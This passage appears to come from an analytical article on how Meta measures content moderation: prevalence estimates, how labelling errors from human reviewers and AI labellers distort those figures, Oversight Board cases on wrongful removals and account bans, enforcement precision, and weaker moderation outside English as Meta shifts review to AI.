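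Changing the rules has a similar effect. In January 2025 Meta announced it would allow more speech. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted that Meta rewrote its hate speech policy to permit some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people. Meta now calls the category "hateful conduct" in its enforcement report. If 300 of every million views were of hate speech under the old rules, and the new rules allow the posts that account for 100 of those views, prevalence falls from 0.03% to 0.02% even when people see the same posts as before.

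The January changes also cut back Meta's automated removals to reduce mistakes, which pushes prevalence up because more rule-breaking posts stay online. In the first quarter of 2025, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. The prevalence of violent content also rose, which Meta attributed partly to its effort to reduce mistakes. For hate speech, looser rules lower prevalence while lighter enforcement raises it, so the figure could stay stable despite two large changes. Meta could separate these effects by labelling one sample under both sets of rules. The advisory group had asked Facebook in 2019 to account for rule changes in its metrics, and Facebook agreed that this was important.

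### Letting AI label the sample

When Meta announced in March 2026 that AI would help measure prevalence, it did not say which models it would use or how people would check them. Meta did not mention AI labelling in the overview of its next report, which covered the first half of 2026. If AI began labelling samples in that period, the new labels could account for part of the reported fall in nudity on Facebook, which Meta credited to better enforcement.

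Pinterest has described its own system in much more detail in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). Every day it draws a sample of content that favors popular posts and posts that its enforcement models score as risky. To correct for this bias, it gives those posts less weight in the calculation, so a post that was ten times as likely to be drawn counts a tenth as much. With this sampling, Pinterest finds 6 to 11 times as many violations as it would in a sample of the same size selected on popularity alone.

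A large language model then labels each post using a policy description that Pinterest's experts have reviewed. Before Pinterest uses the model for a policy, it compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three people. Afterwards, people keep checking a random part of the daily sample. The method costs less than a tenth as much as human review, so Pinterest can afford to measure prevalence daily. Pinterest keeps prevalence levels for sensitive policies confidential, so Meta is more open in this respect.

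Dobi and colleagues also work out what labelling errors do to the result. If p is the true prevalence, r the share of violations that the labeller catches and f the share of harmless content that it wrongly marks, then:

measured prevalence = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Take a true prevalence of 0.1%, a labeller that catches 90% of violations, and one error per 1,000 harmless views. The measured figure is 0.09% + 0.1%, or about 0.19%, nearly double the truth. Because harmless views are so much more common, a tiny error rate among them matters more than missing a tenth of the violations. If Pinterest knows r and f from its human checks, it can work backwards:

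p = (measured prevalence − f) ÷ (r − f)

As a rule of thumb, Pinterest applies this correction when f, the rate of wrongly marked views, reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. Meta reported a prevalence of 0.02–0.03% for hate speech at the end of 2021, so f would reach that threshold with only about one wrongly marked view in 40,000.

The formula also applies to human reviewers, which makes the reported rise in nudity on Instagram ambiguous. If the true figure was 0.10% throughout, reviewers caught about 65% of violations before the new training, and the training fixed the problem. But if the true figure was 0.065%, the same rise would have appeared if reviewers had begun to wrongly mark 3.5 of every 10,000 harmless views as violations. The published numbers fit both explanations, but the first is more likely because Meta changed the training to improve the labels.

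AI labelling adds another risk if similar models both enforce the rules and measure the result. Suppose drug dealers adopt a new code word that the enforcement model classifies as harmless. The model removes all the other drug posts but leaves these up, and they account for 40 of 100,000 sampled views. If the same model labels the sample, it will misclassify all 40, and the measured prevalence will be zero. A labeller that catches 90% of violations, and whose errors are unrelated to the enforcement model's, would find about 36. The enforcement model is especially unsuited to measuring what remains after enforcement, because those views are disproportionately the ones it gets wrong.

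Pinterest therefore keeps its labeller separate from its enforcement models, whose scores only influence which posts enter the sample. Human checks also help, but they have to be large. If people recheck 1,000 of the 100,000 views at random, they have about a two-in-three chance of missing all of the 40. Meta has promised that people will remain in charge of "measuring performance" as it moves to AI enforcement. For prevalence, that promise's value depends on how many views people label themselves and whether they do so before seeing the model's answer.

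## Wrongful removals and weak moderation outside English

Prevalence does not count the harmless posts that Meta takes down, so it can improve while false positives rise. In his defence, Rosen cited the high threshold for automatically removing hate speech. The Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that Meta set up to review its moderation, explained in two decisions how mistakes happened under other rules. Its rulings on individual posts are binding, but Meta only has to respond to the Board's wider recommendations.

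### A breast cancer post and a police cartoon

In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink picture with eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. Facebook's rules banned most such photographs but expressly allowed them for breast cancer awareness. A nudity classifier removed the post anyway, without human involvement. The user appealed. According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, Facebook learned of its mistake only because the Board took the case. Facebook restored the post in December, long after the awareness campaign it was made for had ended.

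Facebook asked the Board to drop the case because the post was back up. The Board refused, and in January 2021 it recommended that users be able to appeal automated nudity removals to a human. It also recommended that Facebook continually check a representative sample of automated removals, which can reveal mistakes that nobody appeals, and publish the number of automated removals under each rule and the proportion that human reviewers later reversed.

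The Board believed the software had failed to read the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese. Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity* disputes this. The model did consider text in images, but Meta couldn't exempt every post containing those words because some people add them to forbidden pictures to get them past the software. Instagram also had far fewer breast cancer posts than rule-breaking nude ones, which left the model with few examples to learn from. This explanation is more convincing than the Board's, and it suggests that classifiers will tend to fail on rare but legitimate posts.

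Meta improved the software in July 2021. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send 2,500 more posts to human reviewers instead of straight to removal, according to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025). Meta said it was still assessing whether to publish the reversal figures. It responded to six recommendations but not to the one about checking a sample.

In the second case, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon in September 2020, during protests over a police killing. It imitated the crest of the national police and showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Facebook removed it 16 months later, when it had been viewed three times and nobody had reported it.

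This time, Meta's software removed the cartoon because it matched a stored image, without a classifier judging it. Meta keeps "banks" of images that its reviewers have found to break the rules. It converts each one into a string of data called a hash, and its software removes any post whose image matches. Two reviewers had to agree before an image went into this type of bank, but the cartoon still ended up by mistake in one for criminal organisations. When the user appealed, Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, which the cartoon didn't break either.

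The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) reports that 215 people appealed against removals of the same image and 210 won. The successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later the cartoon was still in the bank of images that Meta's systems remove automatically. Meta reversed the remaining removals only after the Board took the case. It would not let the Board publish the number of removals because it thought the figure would not fairly reflect the quality of the system.

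Mistakes like this could even improve the published figures. Since nobody had reported the cartoon, its removal would have raised Facebook's proactive rate.

The Board asked Meta to recheck banked images that produce many successful appeals, set deadlines for removing wrongly banked ones, and publish error rates for each policy. Meta accepted the first request in part. Its *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes a "circuit breaker" that pauses enforcement on an image after a small number of successful appeals, and says Meta expected more of its teams to adopt it. Meta declined to publish the error rates, arguing that figures for single banks could confuse people because a later stage may correct a bank's mistake. That objection is fair, but the Board had asked for error rates by policy, not by bank.

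### Account bans

A wrongful ban harms a user much more than a wrongful removal, but until 2026 the Oversight Board had never ruled on a ban. Its first case concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that had been used to threaten a journalist. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (June 2026), the Board upheld the ban but criticised Meta for failing to deal with the threats until the journalist complained to employees she knew.

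The Board also received more than 750 public comments, largely from people who had lost accounts and did not understand why or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material, and some said it had rejected their appeals within moments. People with grievances are the most likely to comment, so the comments are weak evidence of how common wrongful bans are. But the Board's objection to the appeals process doesn't depend on how common they are, because an appeal is not effective if the company runs the case through the same automated process again. The Board wanted human reviewers to have priority in borderline cases, and asked platforms to publish the number of accounts disabled under each rule, broken down by region and language. It issued these as guiding principles instead of formal recommendations because the case was a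 pilot.

*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, July 2026) relayed several cases from the New York Times. A couple who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers, lost their accounts for alleged fraud, and Meta rejected their appeal. The organiser of a Juneteenth group lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. Meta replied that its older tools had made all five bans the newspaper raised. If so, the cases are evidence against the automation Meta had relied on until then, not against its newer AI. On December 2, the Oversight Board took a case in which a human reviewer's decision had led to the ban (*Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case*, 2026).

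### How Meta measures its mistakes

Enforcement precision, which Meta first published in December 2025, comes close to the regular sample check that the Board had requested almost five years earlier. Meta samples items that its systems and reviewers have acted on, and people label each one again:

enforcement precision = correctly actioned items ÷ all actioned items

According to Meta, the estimate covers most enforcement on the two networks and draws on several languages. Unlike the number of successful appeals, it includes mistakes that nobody contested. But it mixes human and automated decisions, so it doesn't show how often the software alone is wrong, which is what the Board asked.

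Precision is easier to measure than prevalence. If people mislabel 2% of items in either direction, a true precision of 90% would be measured as 88.4%, but a true prevalence of 0.05% would be measured as about 2%.

For the third quarter of 2025, Meta put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one in ten removals was wrong. It also said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Suppose people post 100 billion items and Meta removes 900 million, 90 million of them wrongly. Then:

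share of all items removed = 900 million ÷ 100 billion = 0.9%

mistakes as a share of removals = 90 million ÷ 900 million = 10%

mistakes as a share of all items = 90 million ÷ 100 billion = 0.09%

The last figure is bound to be low because Meta removes so little of what people post. Even if every removal were a mistake, the figure would be only 0.9%.

Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* that Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram for the quarter, a combined total of over half a million a day. Neither the precision metric nor this count includes wrongly disabled accounts.

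The overall precision figure also depends heavily on spam. Each quarter, Meta acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook but fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement, according to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025). If it removed 300 million pieces of spam with 92% precision and 8 million violent posts with only 50%, overall precision would still be 91%. Meta estimates precision separately for different types of violation to count its false positives, so it could publish those figures.

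According to Meta, precision had reached about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026. On Instagram, the share of removals that were wrongful therefore fell from as much as 13% to about 8%, a real improvement if Meta labelled both samples in the same way. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta called "a very brief period". Doubling them for one week would raise the quarter's total by about 8%.

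### The cut in automated removals

In January 2025, Meta acknowledged that one or two in ten of its removals might be mistakes. It announced that its automated systems would focus on severe violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. For lesser violations, it would generally wait for a user to report the post. It would also raise the confidence level required for automated removals.

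Meta said its mistakes in the United States fell by about half in the first quarter of 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that they were down by more than 75% on a weekly basis by the next quarter. Both figures refer to the number of mistakes, and Meta was also removing much less. Engadget reported that spam removals on Facebook dropped from 730 million to 366 million in the first quarter. If a company halves its removals and its error rate stays the same, its mistakes also halve. The 75% fall suggests that accuracy improved as well, but Meta would have to publish how many posts it removed in the United States to confirm that.

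The cut was also an unplanned test of Rosen's claim that AI was keeping harmful content down. If he was right, prevalence should have gone up when Meta used less of it. For violent and graphic content on Facebook it did, from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% in the first quarter, and Meta gave its effort to reduce mistakes as one of the reasons. The opposite happened at the end of the year, when prevalence fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% after what Meta described as adjustments to its proactive detection technology. (Changes in labelling had helped raise the level by then.)

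The evidence indicates that somewhat more violent content got through, but Meta reported little change in most other categories. Perhaps the removals it gave up had prevented few views of harmful content, or user reports made up for them. Hate speech figures can't be used to judge the effect of giving up those removals, because Meta loosened its hate speech rules at the same time.

### Languages

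Company-wide averages are least informative about languages with few users, and some of the most serious complaints concern posts in languages other than English. One of Haugen's 2021 complaints to the SEC quoted an internal study of anti-Muslim posts in India, which found that Facebook never flagged much of this content because it lacked Hindi and Bengali classifiers. According to another internal document, Facebook acted on 0.23% of hate speech in Afghanistan, about a ninth of the 2% employees had estimated for the whole platform.

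Facebook told the New York Times that it had invested heavily in detecting hate speech in languages including Hindi and Bengali, and that people worldwide were seeing half as much of it as before. But a fall in worldwide prevalence doesn't answer a complaint about particular languages. Say that 0.5% of all views are of posts in a small language, and that 1% of those are views of hate speech. If the rate in every other language is 0.025%, worldwide prevalence is:

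0.995 × 0.025% + 0.005 × 1% ≈ 0.03%

People who use the small language see hate speech 40 times as often as everyone else, yet the overall rate is similar to the one Facebook reported at the end of 2021.

Meta can also remove too much in one language and too little in another. In 2022 Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy hired by Meta, published a review of Meta's moderation during the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021. It found that Meta had over-enforced its rules on Arabic posts compared with Hebrew ones. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so its software flagged Arabic posts far more often. Meta also sent Arabic posts to reviewers who did not necessarily know the dialect. The consultancy found no intentional bias but considered the effect on Palestinian users biased.

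Meta then built a Hebrew classifier, but in October 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was not using it on Instagram comments because it lacked enough data to make it work properly. After the Hamas attack that month, Meta had also lowered the certainty its software needed to hide a hostile comment in the Palestinian territories from the usual 80% to 25%. This may have caught more abuse, but it also wrongly hid comments from Palestinians in particular.

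According to the leaked documents cited by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, Facebook's software for finding terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77% of the time. This presumably means that 77% of the Arabic posts it deleted were harmless, a precision of 23%. EFF also cites 2025 research by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which found errors in the labelled data for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies hire few annotators who speak those languages. Classifiers trained on this data will repeat the errors.

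The DSA requires figures on moderators and accuracy only for the EU's official languages, which include Maltese and Estonian but not Arabic, Hindi, Bengali or Pashto. The number of moderators also means little without the number of posts they have to review.

### Meta's newer AI

In March 2026 Meta said that its newer AI systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. The gain is hard to judge because the first figure is a share of people and the second is a number of languages. If the 80 languages were the most widely spoken, they would already have covered most people online. The newer systems should still help, because a large language model learns from text in many languages at once and needs fewer labelled examples in each. Meta had lacked such examples for Hebrew.

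Meta's early published results were good. Its systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers and reduced the error rate by over 60%. They stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught, and reduced user reports of celebrity impersonation by 80%. Meta did not break these results down by language.

Meanwhile, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that Meta would use fewer outside moderators. By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). Meta aimed to raise that to more than 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation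 with AI* (2026).

In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's moderation AI struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and often removed posts that broke no rule. They gave no error rates. Harrison Dupré (2026) also relayed their complaint that some teams had shrunk by half (*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta responded that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans "on average" and found 10% more violations.

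Both sides could be right. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 90 in English and 10 in other languages, and the AI makes 70 in English and 17 in other languages. The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 70% more outside English. Meta needs people who read each language well enough to check the AI's decisions to find out whether this is happening, so cutting those reviewers would also make the AI's mistakes harder to measure.
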